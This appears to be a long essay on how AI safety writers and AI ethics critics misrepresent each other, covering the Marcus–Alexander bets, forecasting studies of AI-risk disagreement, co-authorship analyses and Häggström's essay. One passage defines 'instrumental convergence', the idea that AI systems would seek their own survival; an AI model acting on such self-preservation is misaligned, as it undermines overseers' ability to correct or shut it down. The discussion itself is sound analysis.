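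Alexander's main argument is about scale. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. The human brain has about 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, by a rough guess that Alexander calls "irresponsible". If each larger model answers more of the questions, it is hard to see how Marcus can know that the improvement will stop below human level. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right compared with GPT-3's 63 per cent, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too.

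Alexander declined the bet on GPT-4, agreeing that Marcus would find many failures. He published some probabilities instead, and Marcus replied with his own. Alexander thought it 60 per cent likely that general AI would need at least one more major change of approach, and Marcus thought it 90 per cent likely. Alexander gave a 34 per cent chance that it would need the symbolic methods Marcus favours, and Marcus gave 80. They disagreed, but less sharply than readers would expect of a man who had declared AI a dead end and a man who thought it only had to grow. Marcus accepted Alexander's bets on both points, which cannot be settled until there is an AI that most people would call general. Even then they may disagree about who won, because some people see a language model that writes and runs its own code as plain scaling, while Marcus sees it as neurosymbolic AI.

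### After GPT-4

The individual failures on these lists didn't last long. In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* put all 15 prompts to GPT-4, which answered every one correctly. Commenters suspected that the questions were in the training data, but someone tried a couple of rephrased versions and got equally good results. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so anyone who still cites the trophies or the grape juice as a limit of language models is wrong. Alexander correctly predicted that such mistakes would soon disappear.

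Marcus moved to a claim that these results don't refute. GPT-4's makers had said little about how they built it, and Marcus wrote that nobody could therefore predict which tasks it would fail. A model can improve on every list and still be unpredictable in this sense. Safety writers who retell the story often leave out this distinction. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, at least quotes Marcus's own conclusion about GPT-2 instead of claiming that he had declared proof. Its title accuses him of getting current facts wrong, which, if true, would be his own mistake and not a misstatement of his views.

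One commenter under the GPT-4 post proposed a fair test of Marcus's claim. If some classes of problem will stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that new models keep failing. The Tower of Hanoi without tools comes close, since both the models Apple tested and the newer ones in the April 2026 study failed on long solutions. But anyone or anything that makes occasional errors will fail if the solution is long enough, including a person working with a pencil. To find out whether the unreliability is permanent, researchers would have to use unpublished puzzles and measure how much the length at which models fail changes with each generation.

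## Claims about critics' motives, and a few critics taken for all

Besides arguing that a critic is wrong, some safety writers attribute the critic's view to wishful thinking, a desire for status, or a failure to understand the arguments. Such an explanation may be true, but it doesn't show that the view is mistaken, and readers who accept it may not look at the critic's reasons. Writers can also misrepresent critics by quoting a few and drawing a conclusion about everyone who shares their politics.

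### Wishes, intentions and status

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helens wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because "people would like it to be true, myself included". This is a guess about the essay's readers, but it doesn't replace an argument, because Helens follows it with a long list of objections.

Helens also says that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make their points about slow adoption and unreliable tests "with the implicit intention of minimizing the impact of AI", and that they are "trying to pretend AI is normal" by denying that anyone can measure intelligence. Helens offers no evidence of either intention. In passages Helens quotes from their essay, they write that viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact" and that intelligence isn't well defined, least of all on a single scale for comparing species. The second claim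 is narrower than denying that a person is smarter than a mouse. Helens could have written only that their arguments understate AI's impact, whatever they intended, and does write this elsewhere in the piece.

The best argument in Helens's piece is against Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who use AI, and it doesn't depend on motives. Chess players used to make the same comparison. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example and say that machines win there because people are slow. Helens answers that slowness doesn't explain the results in predicting the shapes of proteins, where people got stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90.

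The Effective Altruism Forum post that treated the distraction objection as a contest over status attributes motives more clearly, because it substituted status for reasons that critics had already published. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender rejects a similar explanation of her criticism, that it is "sour grapes", again without attributing that explanation to safety writers.

### Ethics as public relations

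AI ethics critics sometimes complain that safety writers reduce their field to stopping chatbots from saying offensive things. The closest dated example is an August 2022 Vox article about both camps by the journalist Kelsey Piper. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) begins with a fair summary of AI ethics, including the example of a system that refuses women the credit limits it would give a man. According to an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), ethics researchers thought people in the alignment camp were obsessed with problems that might never arise and often didn't know what ethics researchers were working on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed, writing that some people who work on long-term policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems of AI deployment/harms".

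According to Piper, many alignment people thought that a lot of ethics work at the leading laboratories was "basically just glorified public relations", meant to help companies avoid embarrassment without changing the direction of AI development.

Piper was reporting a common opinion and named nobody who held it, so readers can't check the wording, just as they can't with the "pet issues" charge. The opinion concerns only work inside companies. Many ethics critics might share it, since Piper adds that most ethics experts surveyed don't expect leading companies to start putting moral and social concerns first. The opinion fits Gebru and Mitchell badly, because their work at Google embarrassed the company. Chatbots do say offensive things, as Grok did in 2025, but treating that as the whole of AI ethics leaves out credit decisions, wrongful arrests and the treatment of workers.

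Three months after Piper's article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk on AI safety in Texas. Häggström (2024) recounts that Aaronson had only recently learned that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were different things, and told the audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers the last claim exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

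Safety writers also explain scepticism by ignorance. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, argues in *AI Risk Denialism* that most AI researchers are specialists in one branch of the subject, which doesn't make them experts on safety. In July 2023 Scott Alexander gave a similar explanation for the results of a forecasting tournament held the year before. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion hardly changed either figure. Alexander suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months was probably too short for even a smart person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, gave a reason less flattering to himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong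 that he had mostly forgotten that smart people might consider AI overhyped, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them.

If ignorance causes the disagreement, sceptics who study the arguments should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), describes eight weeks of discussion between eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

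The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

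| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

(An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

The sceptics did most of the studying and barely changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

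At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptics was mostly accurate. It said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mainly theoretical, and that people would probably have time to stop dangerous systems. It did not list separately two of the sceptics' own points, that there is little evidence AI would want to harm large numbers of people and that 2100 is too soon. The concerned group may have thought these arguments weaker, since the survey asked for the best ones. But timing was important. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

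The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 40 per cent, and the sceptics at 30. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general beliefs. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others.

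This is good evidence against the idea that anyone who understood the arguments would accept them. It is weaker evidence about critics in general, because the institute chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Being well informed also doesn't prove the sceptics right. In the original tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than it did, and experts predicted five years later.

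### What a survey of experts found

Many people who work on AI nevertheless know little about safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them, mostly academics, how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of it. In the abstract, Field exaggerates this ignorance by saying that only 21 per cent "had heard of" the term, when 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

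Experts who knew the safety terms better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Field concludes that scepticism may "stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". The data support this only weakly. For instrumental convergence the correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. About 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in which Field also took part. They know these terms and worry about the risk, so even this small group could produce much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

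Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions changed little, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but opinions also changed little after 80 hours in the forecasting study.

A critic could also turn the argument around and say that worry comes from not knowing how AI works, since safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning terms such as "Markov random fields". Neither explanation addresses the reasons people gave. One respondent, asked about misconceptions, said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Learning the term "instrumental convergence" wouldn't show whether that person was wrong.

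Researchers can study disagreement without looking for hidden causes. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts their premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. A reader can then check each premise.

### Love and hate

People tend to explain their own side's part in a conflict more kindly than the other side's. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of this tendency among Americans, Israelis and Palestinians. In the first, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated how far either their own party or the opposing one acted out of love for its own side and out of hate for the other. In the last, 331 Americans rated both parties, and the researchers offered half of them money for rating the opposing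 party accurately.

| Whose motives people rated | Love for its own side | Hate for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Own party (first study) | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Opposing party (first study) | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Opposing party, no payment (last study) | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Opposing party, paid for accuracy (last study) | 4.70 | 4.35 |

Both Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans can't be right about both themselves and each other. But Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not an error, and their studies can't show whose account of a particular conflict is correct. The payment had a large effect, which suggests that people can judge opponents more kindly when they have a reason to be careful, though some may also have guessed that kinder answers would earn the money.

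Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same asymmetry in two new samples of more than 600 Americans each. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but did not think better of their own party's motives. This is only a correlation, so people may feel threatened by a party because they already distrust its motives.

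Neither team studied disputes about AI, where the usual accusation is wishful thinking or greed, not hatred. But the conditions are similar. A safety writer who believes critics are delaying measures needed for human survival has reason to feel threatened, and so does an ethics critic who believes talk of extinction protects AI companies. Both should be wary of explanations that make the other side look worse.

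### Motive claims about safety writers

Critics make such claims too. In their statement on the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism, the view that we owe a great deal to people in the far future, a "dangerous ideology". The title of Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) attributes a motive to everybody. The essay quotes the historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of future AI "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have. So each side accuses the other of believing what it would like to be true. The essay also illustrates longtermism with Elon Musk's reported wish for the most cultured and intelligent people to have more children, but people can fear AI without sharing that wish. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* repeats the suspicion that the six-month pause was meant to help Musk catch up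 with his rivals. That might explain Musk's support, but not the thousands of other signatures.

Writers can legitimately cite someone's interests when readers have to take that person's or organisation's word for something. If a company reports a safety test that no outsider can repeat, it matters that the company profits from a good result. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer, applies this to the technology industry's promises about AI, saying that the industry lost credibility by spending years on cryptocurrencies. For the same reason, publications should disclose who pays them. Vox tells readers that a foundation that funds its Future Perfect section got much of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose that the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy paid for their study and helped find the concerned participants. Readers can keep that in mind and still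 check the numbers, which didn't support the explanation some safety writers had offered. Interests can also help explain a mistake once other evidence has shown that the claim is wrong.

### Who is "the left"?

In February 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer published *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). The article opens with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI saying that the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Kagan-Kans agrees, and says that the left as a movement has been unwilling to engage seriously with AI.

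Transformer's evidence is mostly quotations. It gives one passage each from four left-wing magazines (*The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*), all denying that chatbots think or understand. It also cites a podcast host, the writers Tyler Austin Harper and Cory Doctorow, a popular social media post, and Bender, whom it describes as probably the person most responsible for the view that AI is only autocomplete.

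The quotations show that this view is common in left-wing magazines, but not that the people who hold it ignore AI. The sentence from *n+1* credits language models with "unrivaled pattern-processing power", and the one from *The New Republic* mentions the data and labour they need. Someone can deny that a machine understands anything and still want the government to regulate the company that sells it.

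Kagan-Kans also claims that the left contradicts itself by believing both that technology executives are out to replace workers and that their AI can't do the work. These beliefs may be compatible, because employers can replace workers with AI that does the job badly. Doctorow, as quoted in the article, says that employers are firing productive people and replacing them with "janky AI".

The article contains many of its own counterexamples. It mentions the Biden administration, Senator Bernie Sanders (whom it calls a lonely voice) and Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress on AI regulation. Bruenig is on the left and doesn't accept the autocomplete view, and the journalist Aaron Bastani wrote a book in 2019 about using automation to free people from work. By the end, Kagan-Kans says that left-of-centre politicians are doing better than the intellectuals, and that "part of"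 the group is plugging its ears. That conclusion, which is about certain writers and magazines, is much better supported than the headline.

Other left-wing writing counts against the headline. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Current Affairs asks a guest what breakthroughs have occurred so that it can "take the technology seriously", and the guest explains what deep learning has made possible. AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* contains evidence for and against the headline. It quotes the political scientist Alex Williams on how the public might own and direct automation, the kind of question Kagan-Kans says hardly anyone on the left considers. But Williams also says that political parties would have to take up the issue far more forcefully.

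Kagan-Kans is careful with Bender, recognising that her argument about meaning is a philosophical position and noting that she considers some machine learning useful. Kagan-Kans blames those who repeat Bender's view at third hand as though it were a finding about what AI can do, which is a fair criticism of some of them. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that AI's rapid improvement would stall, and three much stronger models came out within weeks.

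The article is less fair when it compares this group to conservatives who denied climate change. It also attributes the group's views to their surroundings. It says people who expect fast progress have tended to leave universities for companies, so those who listen only to academics hear mostly from sceptics. Kagan-Kans applies the same explanation to the industry, which has probably become too optimistic. That makes the explanation more even-handed than most of its kind, but it doesn't show who is right.

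### How the left replied

One reader called the article "deranged" and asked how it could quote "sober and accurate critiques" from the left and then accuse the left of refusing to listen. The reader listed other critiques, including environmental harm, extra work for employees, and companies profiting from other people's writing without consent. Another reader, a historian, agreed that academics had shaped left-wing opinion but thought Kagan-Kans had picked the wrong ones. The historian wrote that humanities scholars worry less about whether language models work than about students who use them before learning to write. The historian too made a claim about motives, calling colleagues' belief that ChatGPT gets everything wrong "cope".

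Published replies also disagreed with one another, which shows that the left hasn't settled on ignoring AI. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejected the charge and described Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter, linking it to the movement from which much AI safety work has grown. A writer for Aftermath, who is both a "hard leftist" and a lover of gadgets, objected to the idea that people's politics determine their attitude to technology. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, accepted part of the criticism. She acknowledged thoughtful rebuttals, but thought that progressives risked losing the political argument and needed to "get our story straight".

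### Differences among the parrots authors

Bender, Mitchell and Gebru, who co-wrote the parrots paper, don't all hold the same views either. Bender has suggested replacing the term "AI" with "mathy maths" or "SALAMI" so that people notice how odd it is to ask whether such a thing understands. She and Alex Hanna wrote a book that calls AI "a con". Mitchell and Gebru, by contrast, have each warned that autonomous or general systems could be dangerous.

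Emily Bender and her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" agree on a good deal, but only Bender co-wrote *The AI Con*, so a writer who quotes the book to show what "the stochastic parrots authors" think has quoted only one of them.

Their admirers also differ. Salvaggio set aside the parrot metaphor when discussing systems of agents in a post on Bluesky. According to *On flocks*, the post went viral on Bluesky, which is one of the places where Transformer found the autocomplete view.

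## Whether misstatement deepens the divide between the groups

When a safety writer misstates a critic, readers come away misinformed. Repeated misstatements might also push the groups further apart, in four steps:

1. Readers learn what a critic thinks from an opponent's summary, and the summary is wrong.
2. The critic sees the summary and answers the summariser's whole group.
3. Members of the two groups deal with each other directly less often.
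4. Fewer people point out errors, so more wrong summaries circulate and the process starts again.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes close to describing this loop. It argues that hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media harden the division between AI safety and AI ethics. It adds that people who then avoid the subject leave caricatures uncorrected, such as the claims that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms. This is plausible, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't measure it, and nobody seems to have tested the whole loop. There is some evidence about the separate steps, much of it from party politics.

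### The four steps

The first step, that misstatement changes what readers think a group believes, has the best support. In one political experiment, some voters read a party's message about a policy, and others also read a rival party's distortion of it. The distortion changed what voters thought the party stood for, even among its own supporters. Those voters had also read the original message, whereas someone who reads a newsletter about AI may see only the newsletter's summary of a critic's argument.

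There is less evidence for the second step. According to Heterodox Academy, Democrats believe that half of Republicans support white nationalism, when 9 per cent do, and Republicans believe that 70 per cent of Democrats say they love America, when 96 per cent do. Correcting such errors makes people like the other party more. So a false picture of critics probably makes readers dislike them. But these findings don't show how critics react to a false picture of themselves.

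Critics have mostly answered the person who misstated their views. Marcus answered Scott Alexander, Pope answered Soares, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered the AI Futures Project. Bender's 2026 post on misreadings of "stochastic parrot" didn't accuse safety writers as a group. The best-known attack on a whole group is Gebru and Torres's paper on "TESCREAL", which links the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how that goal came to dominate AI, not as a reply to anyone's summary of critics' views. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is at all informative.

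Some of the anger has nothing to do with misquotation. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began warning about AI after a decade at Google, Margaret Mitchell criticised him in a Fortune article (2023). She was upset that he hadn't spoken out while he had power there, especially after Gebru lost her job.

Evidence for the third step comes from another political experiment, in which people became less interested in dealing with a peer after hearing that the peer held extreme views. There was little sign that a party label alone had this effect. A summary that makes a critic sound extreme might therefore discourage contact. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the AI Futures Project point by point but later held moderated conversations with its members, so the misreading changed the form of the exchange without ending it.

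Nobody has counted how often writers correct their mistakes with and without direct contact, so the fourth step is a guess. Contact has led to some corrections. Alexander apparently changed "proving" to "provide evidence" after Marcus objected, and a LessWrong author added a note after reading Mitchell's post on parrots. But the Future of Life Institute kept the parrots paper in its footnote even after four of the paper's authors had publicly rejected the letter.

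### Imitating an opponent

People may misstate their opponents' views because it helps them win or because they don't know what their opponents think. *The straw man effect* (2022) gives some evidence on this from a game about ObamaCare, the American health insurance reform. Partisans on both sides had to write down the most common arguments for and against the reform, with a reward for doing well. The researchers used language-processing software to compare the imitations with genuine arguments.

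The players were not very good at imitating the other side, or at telling imitations from genuine arguments. Politically sophisticated players described their own side better than less sophisticated players did, but they were no better at describing the other side. The imitations were less extreme than the real arguments, although people usually picture a straw man as an exaggeration.

Econlib describes a 1972 study in which "hawks" and "doves" wrote statements for both camps, and each camp then rejected those it found too extreme. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements written by doves and 11 of 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by other doves. So the doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, but only by five statements in 40, and the hawks hardly exaggerated.

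Writers on AI have both overstated and understated the views they describe. Alexander made Marcus sound more extreme than he was by using the word "proving". Huw Price made *Nature*'s editorial sound milder than it was by saying that critics think existential risk gets "too much attention".

The 1972 researchers suggested two explanations for exaggeration. People may find it harder to take in information about an opponent's moderate views, or they may exaggerate to weaken the opponent's arguments. A reward for accuracy should reduce the second temptation, yet the ObamaCare players still did poorly, probably partly out of ignorance.

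An expert writing about another expert can quote that person's paper, whereas these players had to guess what a large group of people commonly say. Quoting should prevent many errors, but the AI Futures Project quoted Narayanan and Kapoor at length and still left out the paragraph that contradicted its summary. The finding about sophistication is the most likely to carry over. It suggests that knowing the arguments for AI risk well doesn't help a safety writer describe a critic. Talking with real opponents may help more. In the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants described the sceptics' arguments mostly accurately after weeks of discussion.

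### Who writes papers with whom

If the groups have stopped dealing with each other, it might show in who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examines 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant.

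Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classed authors in the same way, by adding up the scores of their papers.

The paper reports that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are within one community. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. But 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, so the two communities don't look very separate. The paper also reports that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. These two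 numbers give exactly 83.1 per cent if everyone in the counted collaborations belongs to one side or the other. So the calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Writing a safety paper together moves both authors towards the safety end of the scale, so collaborating makes them look like members of the same community. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random. Neither comparison solves this problem, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

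Their other main result, according to the abstract, is that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but the results themselves are about authors. Roytburg and Miller worked out the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety authors and ethics authors, and counted how many ran through the people with the most co-authors. For example, if Ann and Carla have each written with Ben but not with each other, the shortest chain between them runs through Ben.

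| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The 88.1 per cent figure hardly changes when the labels are random. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and this has little to do with safety or ethics. The last row is better evidence of a divide, since about a fifth fewer pairs are within reach of each other than with random labels.

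Even if the divide in co-authorship is real, it needn't come from misstatement. Heart specialists and skin specialists would produce similar numbers because they work on different topics and trained in different departments. Roytburg and Miller mention separate conferences, funding and academic departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Roytburg and Miller suggest that arguments between the fields lie behind the separation, including the objection that extinction risk is a distraction, but they didn't test this or study how either group describes the other.

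Roytburg and Miller's paper also makes two mistakes about the critics. It cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for a critique of longtermism, which that paper doesn't discuss. It also treats "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium as common ground, although four of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected the letter that proposed it. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to unite, so hostility probably doesn't explain these mistakes.

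### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers by topic rather than by authorship. They used 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and labelled each paper with up to three kinds of risk. Ethics papers were most often about discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers were most often about badly specified or badly tested systems.

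Seven kinds of problem appeared in both AI ethics and AI safety research, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often ask different questions about the same problem. With benchmarks, for example, ethics researchers are interested in fair outcomes, while safety researchers want to measure robustness and dangerous abilities.

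Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a program turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two fields year by year. The fields have become more alike, with safety papers moving towards the average ethics paper. A loop that drove the groups' research apart should have made them less alike. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound similar. They also excluded blog posts, where many of the misstatements appear, so relations on the forums could have got worse while the research converged.

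A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues looked at how the safety community forms its views. It covered web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to the abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study found that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but may also lead its members to think alike. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

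In a community like that, a wrong summary by a respected writer could spread widely before anyone checked it. But forum readers have caught such errors. A commenter on LessWrong corrected the claim that the parrots paper describes Markov chains, and one of Lawrence Chan's readers found the line in Apple's appendix that Chan had missed. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics as deeply, so their work can't show which community is more closed.

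### Häggström's account of the quarrel

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, had expected to find the AI ethics and AI safety camps each telling the other to stop taking up attention. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he concluded that such calls come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp".

He documents several of them, including *Nature*'s editorial. He also quotes Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". But he doesn't count the calls on each side, and part of his evidence is that safety people he talks to "pretty much never" express annoyance at ethicists' actual work. Kelsey Piper, by contrast, reported that many alignment people saw much of the ethics work at leading laboratories as glorified public relations. Yudkowsky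 and Mowshowitz have complained that ethical concerns got in the way of their own concerns.

Häggström describes AI ethics fairly, as covering bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. He also treats the objection that AI safety distracts from AI ethics as a question for research. AI safety could take a larger share of a fixed amount of attention, or it could increase the total so much that AI ethics gets more too. He thinks the early evidence favours the second possibility but doesn't call it conclusive.

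Häggström is much less fair about why ethicists dismiss extinction risk. He writes that they rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that when they do, their counterarguments tend to "disintegrate upon closer inspection". The example he gives as typical is his own panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, but the essay doesn't say what she argued, so readers have to take her opponent's word. One debate also can't represent a whole field. Just before this example, Häggström answers a published objection by Vincent Müller, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of AI, and Michael Cannon. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong.

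Häggström decides that ethicists lack good arguments and looks for psychological explanations, which he labels as speculation. One is that people who keep opening their talks with jokes about science fiction may come to believe that the subject is silly. Another is that ethicists who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He supports this with Andrew Critch's report that a small percentage of AI professionals think the world would be fairer if everyone died, but Critch was describing AI professionals in general, not ethicists. A simpler explanation is that many ethics critics think the probability of extinction is negligible.

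In his third explanation, Häggström holds his own side partly responsible. Safety writers have often appealed to the interests of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, which may have made the danger sound less urgent. He has become less keen on this argument and suggests that others use it less too. This explanation is more useful than the other two, because safety writers can act on it whether or not he is right about the ethicists.

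Häggström also accuses critics of misquoting Hinton, who had said that superhuman AI is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the addition in their TESCREAL paper. The shortened quotation still accurately shows how Hinton ranks the two threats, but if they used it to suggest that he doesn't care about discrimination, they made a straw man of him. Häggström calls the cut "malicious", but the omission alone doesn't show why they made it.

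Häggström treats another of Torres's arguments better. He used to think it absurd to group safety writers with people who want AI companies to race ahead, but he understood the idea a little better after catching up on Torres's latest arguments, including a podcast conversation. He also adds evidence for it, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction and then carried on racing.

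The essay ends with a call for ethicists and safety researchers to unite. Ethicists might not feel welcome after reading that their politics may keep them from understanding the danger.

### Calls for common cause

Häggström borrows his ending from Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people worried about racist AI and people worried about murderous AI "need to get on the same side right away". He argued that the leading companies don't know how to control their products, so neither group can get what it wants. Alexander had overstated Marcus's conclusion about GPT-2 six months earlier, and in 2025 he was the main writer of the reply that misdescribed Narayanan and Kapoor. That reply didn't prevent cooperation either, since Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors within months.

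Misstatement doesn't have to lead to a lasting break, as these cases show. We can't tell from them how often it does, because people who agree to a moderated conversation are unusually patient, and those who gave up after being repeatedly misquoted wouldn't appear in a joint statement.

A researcher who works on solar geoengineering made the most detailed proposal for an alliance, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum around the time of GPT-4's release. The post argues that both groups should worry about the power of a few AI companies to take risks with other people's lives. It argues that if language models are stochastic parrots, the pursuit of general intelligence gives these companies an excuse for the enormous harm their unintelligent systems do, while if superintelligence is near, the companies are risking everyone's survival. In both cases the post recommends slowing or stopping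 the research, reducing the hype, and using competition law, copyright suits and legal liability against the companies.

The post credits the ethics critics with identifying the source of the harm and with being better at tempering hype, while safety people may have sped up AI development. In return, safety researchers could offer urgency and some useful methods, such as training models on human ratings, which has made chatbots less offensive. The post acknowledges that members of the two groups have serious personal and ethical problems with each other, but argues that they can still work together politically.

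The proposed alliance avoids a good deal of misstatement, because allies don't need to agree on what language models understand. But they would still disagree about hype. Gebru and her co-authors think that warnings about all-powerful machines are themselves hype and help the companies, so they would see an ally who kept issuing them as working against the alliance. Safety writers could hardly stop, since that danger is their main reason for joining.

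One reader of the post worried about honesty, because people in a coalition might keep quiet about an argument that their allies would find weird. Another reader accepted that this was a real drawback, but replied that allies also bring knowledge that no single group has. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from Transformer, suggests that the coalition never came about on a large scale. It argues that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before they had built a movement with broad appeal.
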